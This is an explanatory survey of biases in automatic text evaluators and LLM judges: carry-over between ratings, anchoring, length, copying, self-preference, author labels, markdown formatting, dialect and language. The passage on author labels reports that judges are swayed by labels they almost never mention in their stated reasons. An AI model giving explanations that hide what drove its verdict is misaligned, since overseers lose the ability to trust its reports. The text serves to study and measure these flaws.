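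Sometimes the prompt itself mixes fluency and coherence. With a "coherence" prompt in *Model vs. User* (2026), the evaluator gives one score from 1 to 100 for connections between sentences, grammar, vocabulary and natural language use. The scale pairs poor organisation with poor grammar, so a well-organised text full of grammar errors doesn't fit any of the bands. Both damaged versions of the passage about Priya should lose points under this prompt. Such a score can help find gibberish, but "coherence" is a misleading name for it.

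### How one rating affects the next

Asking a language model judge for four ratings in one answer takes less computation than asking four times. But the model's output depends on the text it has already produced, so the first rating can influence the rest.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate SummEval's summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. GPT-4's coherence and consistency ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. The human correlation is low partly because people rated nearly every summary 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate.

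They also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5, and measured agreement with the experts' coherence ratings:

| Place of coherence in the answer | Tau with expert ratings |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

Agreement is highest when coherence comes first, though the differences are small. This experiment is better evidence of carry-over than the 0.979 figure, because a judge with a single general impression would give similar ratings in any order.

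Part of the overlap comes from rating all the criteria together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested separate prompts on student essays in Portuguese, which the judges scored on five criteria. It measures halo, the correlation between a rater's scores for different criteria beyond what the quality of the essays explains. Across six cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. About half the halo remained, which is consistent with the damaged-text results, where GPT-3.5 confused the dimensions despite separate prompts.

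Ratings from another source can have the same effect. Chaudhary and colleagues left the summaries unchanged but told Google's Gemini that a human expert had given a rating from the opposite end of the scale. Only about 5% of its coherence ratings and 6% of its fluency ratings stayed the same. Its agreement with the experts on coherence fell from an alpha of 0.29 to −0.49. This is an extreme test, since deferring to a human expert may be reasonable when the model cannot detect that the rating is false.

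Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a less forceful cue. Their prompt described an unchanged text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which they had chosen at random from below 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models gave lower ratings than they did without this information, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the effect in the one combination of model and task where they tried it. The earlier scores were for the whole text, so this is only indirect evidence that a fluency rating affects a coherence rating.

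The safest way to keep one score from influencing the next is to ask about each dimension separately and leave earlier scores out of the prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main runs for this reason. UniEval avoids the problem because it runs the model separately for each question.

### Human raters blur dimensions too

People also have trouble rating the dimensions separately. SummEval's crowd workers tended to give similar scores on all four dimensions, and Xiao and colleagues report that human ratings of summaries mix qualities that are supposed to be distinct. Since human raters don't separate the dimensions perfectly, it would be unfair to expect an evaluator that might replace them to do so.

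LLM judges may be no worse than trained raters at keeping criteria apart. Sunkavalli had judges and two trained people score two sets of English essays on the same criteria. On one set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the people. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But an earlier comparison in the same study, in which judges and people scored different essays, suggested the opposite. The values also depend heavily on how halo is calculated, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

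If the human ratings mix the dimensions, they are an imperfect standard for the test at the start of this section. UniEval's relevance version may follow coherence ratings so closely partly because the experts let one impression affect both their relevance and coherence ratings. Choosing evaluators by their correlation with such ratings could then favour those that mix the dimensions in the same way. Tests on deliberately damaged text largely avoid this problem, because the known change determines which score should fall.

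Clear definitions helped the human annotators more than they helped GPT-3.5. When Xinyu Hu and colleagues gave annotators detailed definitions, their judgements of which kinds of damage to a text affect which dimensions of quality matched the researchers' expectations 94% of the time, compared with 77% when they saw only the dimensions' names. Some improvement was likely because the researchers wrote both the definitions and the expectations. GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed when it was given the same definitions.

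An evaluator that does not separate fluency from coherence can replace human raters with little loss if they blur the two just as much. Its scores are still a poor guide to what needs repair in a text, even if people make the same mistake. Anyone who needs separate scores can test an evaluator by damaging fifty of their own texts in the two ways shown above and checking that only the score for the damaged quality falls each time.

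## Bias toward longer or shorter text

None of UniEval's questions mentions length, but a text's length can still affect its scores. The scoring formula may depend on the number of sentences, the evaluator may have learned to associate length with quality, and an LLM judge may score long answers higher just for being long.

### How sentence scores add up

UniEval averages its fluency scores over sentences, so one bad sentence lowers the score less in a longer text. If that sentence scores 0.10 and all the others score 0.95, a four-sentence text gets 0.74, an eight-sentence text 0.84 and a twenty-sentence text 0.91.

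That is sometimes fair. Eight sentences with two bad ones also get 0.74, because an average depends on the share of bad sentences rather than their number. But the averages of short texts vary more. If every sentence has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, a one-sentence text scores either 0.95 or 0.10, while a text of twenty sentences nearly always scores between 0.78 and 0.95. A ranking by fluency would put most of the short texts at the top and the rest at the bottom, even though all the writers are equally fluent.

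UniEval's coherence score may favor shorter text. UniEval scores coherence once for the whole text and is trained to reject a summary with even one sentence that doesn't belong, so each added sentence could bring the score down.

Engagingness in dialogue is the sum of a reply's sentence scores, so it grows with length. In Zhong's example, the two-sentence reply scores 1.75. Adding a dull third sentence that scores 0.30 would raise the sum to 2.05 but lower the average per sentence from about 0.88 to 0.68. The "overall" score would rise from 1.12 to 1.18 if the other four scores stayed the same. Ranking replies by "overall" therefore partly ranks them by their number of sentences. Dividing engagingness by the number of sentences would remove this effect, but Zhong and colleagues report no results for that version.

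The input limit also affects the scores of long texts. A 3,000-token report's coherence score would be based on roughly its first third, so a contradiction on the last page would not lower it. Fluency scores don't have this problem because the program submits one sentence at a time.

### Length as a clue in dialogue ratings

An evaluator can also predict human ratings from length without judging quality. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared evaluators of chatbot replies with two simple features, the reply's length and its perplexity under GPT-2. Both ignore the conversation, so neither can show whether a reply fits it. Such features are confounders, which correlate with human ratings in one dataset without measuring quality itself. For example, if a dataset contained only professional writing and ungrammatical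 nonsense, a grammar checker would appear to be excellent at evaluating conversation.

Durmus and colleagues tested three learned evaluators of reply quality. DialogRPT learned from replies and upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. MAUDE learned to distinguish real replies from damaged ones, much as UniEval did. USL-H scores three aspects of a reply and combines them. These are their Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat:

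| Evaluator | Human ratings | Length | Perplexity | Length and perplexity combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.117 | 0.272 | −0.011 | 0.276 |
| MAUDE | 0.135 | −0.191 | 0.243 | −0.148 |
| USL-H | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.037 | 0.355 |

USL-H was the best of the three evaluators, but its scores followed length more closely than they followed human ratings. Length and perplexity combined predicted human ratings significantly better than any of the three, although neither did so alone.

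The results differed on two other datasets. On PersonaChat, where each speaker plays a character, USL-H did best with a correlation of 0.496, and the combined features came close. On DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H, which reached only 0.094. USL-H's scores rose with length on PersonaChat (0.506) but fell on DailyDialog (−0.208). A fixed bias toward long replies wouldn't produce that reversal, so part of the correlation with length probably comes from other characteristics of the long replies in each dataset.

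Copying was a similar confounder for groundedness. On conversations based on Wikipedia articles, USL-H had a correlation of 0.298 with human judgements and 0.515 with the average length of the passages a reply copied from the article.

Comparing USL-H's correlation with length (0.359) to its correlation with human ratings (0.318) somewhat exaggerates its length bias. Human ratings contain random error, which lowers any correlation with them, and word counts don't. Also, if people rate longer replies higher, a good evaluator's scores should correlate with length to some extent.

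Durmus and colleagues did not test UniEval, so their results don't show that it relies on length. Their results do mean that doing well on Topical-Chat is weaker evidence than it seems, and UniEval's main dialogue results come from that dataset. Zhong and colleagues compare UniEval with other evaluators on Topical-Chat, but not with a word count. UniEval's 0.613 is well above USL-H's 0.318, but the first figure is for coherence alone and the second is for overall reply quality.

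UniEval's training for engagingness could also teach it to use length. The engaging examples are real replies, while DialoGPT, a small chatbot, generated the dull ones in response to just one sentence. The paper's example of a dull reply is "i'm so glad i'm not the only one who thinks this." If the chatbot's replies are usually shorter than the real ones, length could be enough to identify many of them, and adding up the sentence scores would strengthen the effect. Length is less useful for telling good fluency and coherence examples from bad ones, because replacing a sentence leaves the number of sentences unchanged, and the fluency rules lengthen about as many texts as they shorten.

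Even an untrained metric can produce scores that correlate with text length. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) presents a relevance score that weights each three-token sequence in the source by importance, then adds up the weights of those that appear in the summary. On SummEval, the score's Pearson correlation was 0.24 with human ratings of relevance and 0.32 with summary length. On scientific papers, the correlations were 0.42 with relevance and 0.40 with length. On government reports, they were 0.15 with relevance and only 0.02 with length.

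The score does include a penalty for length, but it has little effect on ordinary summaries. The penalty multiplies the sum by

1 ÷ (1 + exp(20 × summary length ÷ source length − 10))

This score's length penalty halves the score of a summary half as long as its source, but lowers the score of one a tenth as long by only 0.03%. The penalty keeps a copy of the whole article from getting the top score, but the longer of two normal summaries still has more chances to match. These figures apply only to this score.

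Human raters can have the same bias. Gigant and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who rated summaries without a reference favoured longer ones. An evaluator that imitates such ratings accurately will also favour longer summaries.

### Do LLM judges prefer long answers?

Early LLM judges appeared to strongly favor longer answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports a win rate, roughly the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models for either concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, had a win rate of 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 reached 24.4%, above the 15.8% that the June 2023 version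 of GPT-4 got with its normal answers.

Detailed answers also contain more information, so GPT-4 Turbo wasn't necessarily rewarding length itself. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated the two by having GPT-4 compare its normal answers with altered versions. Either repeating an answer three times or filling it with unrelated details reduced its win rate to below 50%. Answers with more relevant detail did better than normal ones, and concise answers did worse. GPT-4 therefore seems to have favoured information more than length.

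A much larger test, run in March and April 2026, found almost no effect. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions with human verdicts. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011. With that many pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so these results are indistinguishable from zero.

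The results were very different when Soumik (2026) tested five of the same judges in *Judging the Judges*. The test used 50 artificial pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the expected verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter in 16% would score +0.44.

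| Judge | Bias score on expanded answers (Soumik) | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.27. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favour the longer answers, Gemini Flash probably does, and the other two may have no preference. Content also affects the judges' choices. On 25 further pairs where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

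Both results can be right. Two MT-Bench answers usually differ in accuracy, completeness and much else, so length rarely determines which one a judge prefers. Soumik's pairs lack most of those differences. Suppose one MT-Bench pair in ten is as closely matched as Soumik's, and Llama shows the same length preference of 0.44 on those pairs and none on the rest. Its preference over all pairs would then be 0.044, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly the same size.

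That is still far above the measured 0.001, so there are probably other reasons. A judge may favour detail on some questions and brevity on others, in which case the effects partly cancel out. The two studies also used different prompts. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt, turned off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, and warn against assuming that their finding holds for other prompts. They also don't report how strongly the human verdicts on MT-Bench correlate with length. If people slightly preferred longer answers there, a judge whose verdicts didn't correlate with length would favour shorter answers slightly more than people do.

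Neither study specifically examined fluency or coherence. Soumik's result is probably the more relevant warning for comparing current systems on those qualities, because the systems' outputs are often so close that a small preference can determine which one is rated higher.

### Detecting a length effect

The simplest check is to count the words in each text and correlate the counts with the human ratings. If an evaluator's scores correlate with the ratings no better than the word counts do, that correlation is no evidence that the evaluator measures quality. This check doesn't require running UniEval, because Zhong's repository contains its scores and the human ratings for SummEval and Topical-Chat.

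An evaluator that beats the word count may still owe part of its success to length. Partial correlation estimates how much agreement with people remains once length is held constant:

partial r = (r_EH − r_EL × r_HL) ÷ √((1 − r_EL²)(1 − r_HL²))

Here r_EH is the correlation between evaluator and human ratings, r_EL between evaluator ratings and length, and r_HL between human ratings and length. For USL-H on Topical-Chat, r_EH is 0.318 and r_EL is 0.359. If r_HL were 0.30, a value assumed for this example, the partial correlation would be 0.24, about three quarters of r_EH, even though USL-H correlates more strongly with length than with human ratings.

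*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate answers about images, describes another measure for judges that choose between two answers. The measure is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 0.20. The correlation between length and verdict can be positive just because longer answers are usually better, but this measure accounts for which answer is better.

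### Correcting for length

One correction is to compare only texts of similar length. AlpacaEval uses the same baseline answer however long the tested answer is. AdapAlpaca, a version by Hu, Song and colleagues, has baseline answers of several lengths and picks one in the same length range as the tested answer. In one of their examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long answer to a short baseline, while people preferred the short one. With a baseline of similar length, GPT-4 and the people agreed. The same idea works for summaries, for instance by comparing systems only on articles where their summaries differ in length by no more than 10%. However, this discards data, and the remaining articles may not be typical.

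Regression can use all the data. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer as

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ s) + instruction)

where logistic(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model term represents how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows some instructions to suit one of them better. The number φ is the strength of the length effect, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts only slightly more than a large one.

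Take an invented case with a model term of −0.40, an instruction term of 0, φ = 1.0 and s = 500 characters. The tested answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1.2) = 0.83:

- With the length term, P(win) = logistic(−0.40 + 0.83) = 0.61.
- Without it, P(win) = logistic(−0.40) = 0.40.

The regression predicts that the longer answer will probably win, but that it would probably lose if both answers were the same length. Averaging the equal-length probability over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

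These are the win rates for four models, in per cent, when asked for concise or detailed answers:

| Model | Concise, original | Detailed, original | Concise, controlled | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The correction almost eliminates the gap for Mixtral and greatly reduces it for GPT-4 Turbo, but for the older GPT-4 the gap shrinks only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Across 38 models, the correction raises the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

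A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting short a model's worst answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

Another option is to train the evaluator to ignore the confounder. Durmus and colleagues did this for faithfulness in summaries, where the confounder was copying from the article. They trained a model to judge faithfulness while removing information that a second component could use to predict the amount of copying. Among systems that were faithful without copying much, the evaluator's accuracy at picking the better of two systems rose from 27.7% to 59.2%. The same method could in principle work for length, but they didn't test that.

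### When length is part of quality

Correcting for length can also remove credit for details that readers want. The correction by Dubois and colleagues raised the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers from 22.9% to 41.9%, but if those answers left out details that readers need, some of the original losses were justified. The regression estimates the win rate if both answers were the same length, so it doesn't measure which answer is more useful as written.

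Whether to correct for length depends on the dimension being scored. SummEval defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences, so adding good sentences shouldn't change it. A length effect on fluency scores is suspicious unless the longer texts contain a different share of bad sentences. For coherence, people may be right to rate a long text lower because it is harder to organise, and controlling for length would then hide a real weakness of systems that write too much. For relevance and engagingness, extra length can add useful content or just padding, and word count doesn't distinguish between them. In these cases, it is safer to report both the original and length-controlled results, along with the average length of each system's texts.

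## Bias toward particular styles and sources of text

An evaluator trained on one kind of text may give lower scores to good text of other kinds. LLM judges were trained on far more varied text than UniEval was, but their ratings can still depend on a text's formatting, how predictable its wording is, what language it is in or who supposedly wrote it.

### What UniEval learned from news

All of UniEval's training summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of articles from two news outlets. Zhong and colleagues write that the intact examples were the reference summaries. If so, many of the summaries labeled "Yes" for coherence were probably not very coherent. Such references are often joined bullet points, and some contain links or teasers for other articles. They averaged only 3.26 out of 5 for coherence in SummEval.

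The articles' first three sentences, which the released script uses instead, are better examples. One of SummEval's systems simply copies them, and the experts gave it 4.16 for coherence and 4.94 for fluency. With either source, though, every intact example is a few sentences of news prose. In other kinds of writing, ordinary features can look like the damage that UniEval learned to reject:

| Kind of text | Ordinary feature | Similar damage in UniEval's training |
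|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Sentence fragments, sudden changes of scene | Deleted words, a sentence from another text |
| Transcribed speech | Repeated words and false starts | Repeated or shuffled words |
| Lists | Items without verbs or links between them | Deleted words, a sentence from another text |
| Technical prose | Long terms repeated word for word | Repeated words |

This table is inferred from the training rules, and Zhong and colleagues did not test UniEval on any of these kinds of text. They tested fluency on only one unfamiliar kind, short sentences about restaurants and hotels. Unfamiliar style may not explain UniEval's poor rankings in *UniSumEval*, which includes science fiction and meetings, because those rankings concern faithfulness and the summarisers were also newer than SummEval's. UniEval was trained and tested only in English, which Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation.

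### Copied wording

The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail tend to copy from the article, and a summary made of the article's opening sentences is entirely copied. An evaluator trained on such summaries could learn to treat copying as a sign of quality.

On SummEval, that would partly work. One measure of copying is the average length of the copied passage that each word of a summary belongs to. Ranking the systems by this measure gives a tau of 0.65 with the consistency ratings, 0.39 with fluency and 0.16 with coherence. With only 17 systems, the correlation with consistency is far too high to be chance, the one with fluency is only just beyond what chance would usually produce, and the one with coherence could easily be chance. The link with consistency makes sense, because a sentence taken from the article is nearly always true to it.

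Zhong and colleagues compared evaluators on two sets of news summaries with human ratings of consistency. The summaries in one set mostly copy the article, while those in the other, XSum, often use words that the article doesn't contain. These are the values of rho:

| Evaluator | Mostly copied | Mostly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.318 | −0.049 |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.008 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 |
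| UniEval, consistency version | 0.662 | 0.488 |

BARTScore does slightly better than UniEval on copied text but much worse on reworded text. UniEval's performance also drops on reworded text, but much less. The two sets contain different articles and probably different errors, so the comparison doesn't hold quality constant, and copying may explain only part of each drop. The comparison also doesn't directly measure fluency or coherence.

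Durmus and colleagues tried adversarial training, which addresses this problem and more than doubled their evaluator's accuracy on systems that are faithful without copying much.

### Familiar wording and the judge's own text

Evaluators that score text by its probability favour common words. *OpenMEVA* (2021), a benchmark for evaluators of machine-written stories, includes a test that replaces words with synonyms. Changing "happy" to "joyful" can shift a story's perplexity considerably, although the story is no better or worse. UniEval isn't affected as directly, because it computes the probability of the answer "Yes" rather than of the text.

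A model assigns especially high probability to its own output, so BARTScore, for example, gives higher scores to BART's summaries. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) examines this self-preference in BARTScore and two similar evaluators, T5Score and GPTScore, and concludes that the higher scores don't necessarily indicate better text.

Prompted judges can have the same bias. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's news summaries above summaries by professional writers, even where people had preferred the writers' versions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Wataoka and colleagues, who suggest that self-preference may be part of a more general preference for low-perplexity text. If so, a judge would also favour other models' text if it was predictable enough.

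Model-written text may be better than human-written text, and this has become more plausible since 2023. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than human-written ones, so a judge that does the same isn't necessarily biased.

One way to separate the two explanations is to subtract people's preference from the judge's. Suppose a judge gives its own model's summaries an average of 4.6 for coherence and another model's 4.2, while people give them 4.4 and 4.2. The judge's gap is 0.4 and the human gap is 0.2, so only the remaining 0.2 is evidence of self-preference. This works only if the human ratings are reliable, and the people who compared the GPT-3.5 summaries with those by the writers agreed very little with each other.

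Another way to test for self-preference is to make the texts as similar as possible. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer the same 50 questions, with matching instructions on depth and style. The five judges' preferences varied and didn't consistently favor their own model families. But the answers could still differ in accuracy or completeness, so this doesn't rule out self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examines whether tests of self-preference measure what they are supposed to.

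### Labels that judges don't mention

A judge can also favour a text because of what the prompt says about its author. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, the prompt stated, for example, that a human had written one text and a language model the other. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts, to hold quality constant.

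The table gives the results for stories. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first story when that story had the first label in the column heading and how often the judge chose it when it had the second label.

| Judge | Human, not language model | 2025, not 1950 | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
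| Gemma 3 (27B) | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 11 | 14 | 46 |

Labels giving the author's gender changed the results by no more than about 6 points, in no consistent direction. The smallest figures in the table may therefore be due to chance, but most are far too large to be explained by chance.

The judges also had to give a reason for each choice. For stories, they mentioned the human or model label in at most 1.5% of their reasons, the date in at most 5% and the author's education in at most 13%. Averaged over all label types, the shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18), and mentions were rarer (2% against 10%). This difference matters for coherence and fluency, which leave more room for opinion than a factual answer does. Because judges rarely mention the labels that sway them,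 reading their explanations is a poor way to check them for bias.

These six judges preferred text labelled as human-written to text labelled as model-written. So if a judge favours model-written text when there are no labels, the wording is a more likely cause than a preference for model authorship. Although all six judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, leaving system names, authors and dates out of the prompt is still an easy precaution.

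### Formatting

Soumik also tested whether judges prefer markdown (a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose. Each of the 50 pairs had the same content in both formats, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. The bias score, calculated as in the length test, is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
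|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| **All topics** | **+0.76** | **+0.72** | **+0.68** | **+0.40** | **+0.10** |

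For every judge except GPT-4o, this preference is much stronger than its preference for whichever answer came first, which was at most 0.04.

Markdown may be easier to read, particularly in technical answers, where the scores are highest. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o in 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so neither format was clearly better for them. Two readers are too few to establish what people generally prefer, but judges that choose markdown more than 90% of the time probably favor it too strongly.

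The judges chose the better answer overall and did not rate fluency or coherence. Formatting may well affect coherence ratings too, because headings and bullet points make a text look organised even when its sentences do not connect.

### Dialects and other languages

Text in a dialect can be perfectly fluent to the people who speak it. Sun and colleagues proposed a test of whether an evaluator respects this, which *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) describes and adapts. The test compares a sentence with two others, one that means the same in another variety of the language and one in the same variety with a different meaning. An evaluator fails if it rates the changed meaning as equally or more similar to the original. Here is an invented example with ROUGE-1:

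| Sentence | Words shared with "I am not going to the shop" | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| I'm no gaun tae the shop (Scots, same meaning) | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| I am now going to the shop (opposite meaning) | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |

ROUGE-1 clearly fails. The adapted version starts from machine translations that human raters gave full marks, so their quality is largely constant. Four different translations of a sentence make six pairs, and the researchers change the meaning of one translation in each pair by hand.

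Sun and colleagues argue that existing evaluators may penalise some dialects, according to the survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024). To address this, they use NANO to train models further before using them as evaluators, and the survey reports that this helps with robustness to dialect.

The test would need to change for UniEval's fluency score, which doesn't compare two texts. A modified test could check whether a good sentence in dialect scores higher than a standard English sentence with its words shuffled. UniEval's intact examples are news prose, so it may well do poorly on this test, but that is a guess.

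Second-language writing is a harder case because it can contain real errors. A wrong verb form is a fault under SummEval's definition of fluency, whoever wrote it, so a lower score for it is not a bias. But an unusual phrase also raises perplexity, even when it is correct. A fair test would compare native and second-language sentences that raters consider equally grammatical.

Between languages, there is direct evidence of bias. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. The prompt told them to ignore the language. Preference for English is then

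accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has a preference of 0.30. Because translation keeps the content the same, an unbiased judge should have a preference of about 0.

Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, judges differed. Aya Expanse still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, which was trained specifically as a multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the other language. When both answers were in the same language, judges were less accurate in Asian languages than in European ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance.

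Translated answers might be less natural than the English originals, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether perplexity explains the bias. They fitted this model to the judges' preferences:

preference = a + b × difference in log perplexity + c(language)

The last term is a separate adjustment for each language. If perplexity fully explained the preferences, adding this term would make no difference. In the comparisons Zhou and colleagues plot for M-Prometheus, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language term improved the fit, most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They acknowledge that their perplexity figures also reflect how an answer is phrased, which could exaggerate the effect of language.

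The study measures whether judges recognise correct answers, not how they rate fluency. Still, its results are a good reason not to compare a system's fluency score in Swahili with its score in English.

### Searching for unknown biases

Tests like these find only biases that someone has thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search. Their program starts with seven known biases and repeats four steps:

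1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a known bias, without correcting it.
2. The judge under test chooses between the answers and explains its choice.
3. When the judge chooses the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further. The teacher uses the explanation to suggest what misled it.
4. The program rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset to match each new suggestion. If the judge's error rate rises, the suggestion joins the list of biases.

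The program found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models. The rewriting raised the models' average error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. One bias was a preference for answers that repeat the source or reference word for word, which suggests that LLM judges can also reward copying. Another was a preference for new or unusual information.

The count of biases is probably too high. Any rise in the error rate counts as a bias, and with about 620 pairs of answers, a rise of a point or two can be due to chance. The search may also miss some biases, because its suggestions come from judges' explanations, and Marioriyad and colleagues found that such explanations rarely mention the labels that influenced a choice.

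The rewritten answers were also longer, which complicates the result. On another dataset, rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the answers back to their original length reduced it to 27.9%. For Mistral, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues reasonably take the remaining increase as evidence that length isn't the only cause, but most of the effect disappeared. Cutting the answers may also have removed wording that triggered the other biases, so the exact share due to length is unknown.

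### What reduces these biases

Soumik compares several remedies, including asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing, and a "combined" method that adds a list of criteria and runs the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders. If the two runs disagree, the result is a tie. The table shows how often each judge's choice matched the correct label, in per cent. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

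| Judge | MT-Bench, basic prompt | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
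| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Of these three methods, the combined one gives the best results on MT-Bench for four of the five judges, although its lead is very small for GPT-4o. On LLMBar, it does worse than the basic prompt for three judges. Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that calls more ties can agree with them more often. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. Reasoning first is the safer choice because it never lowered agreement.

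An evaluator's agreement and its style bias can increase together. With the combined method, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points, and its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's preference to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both preferences were still strong.

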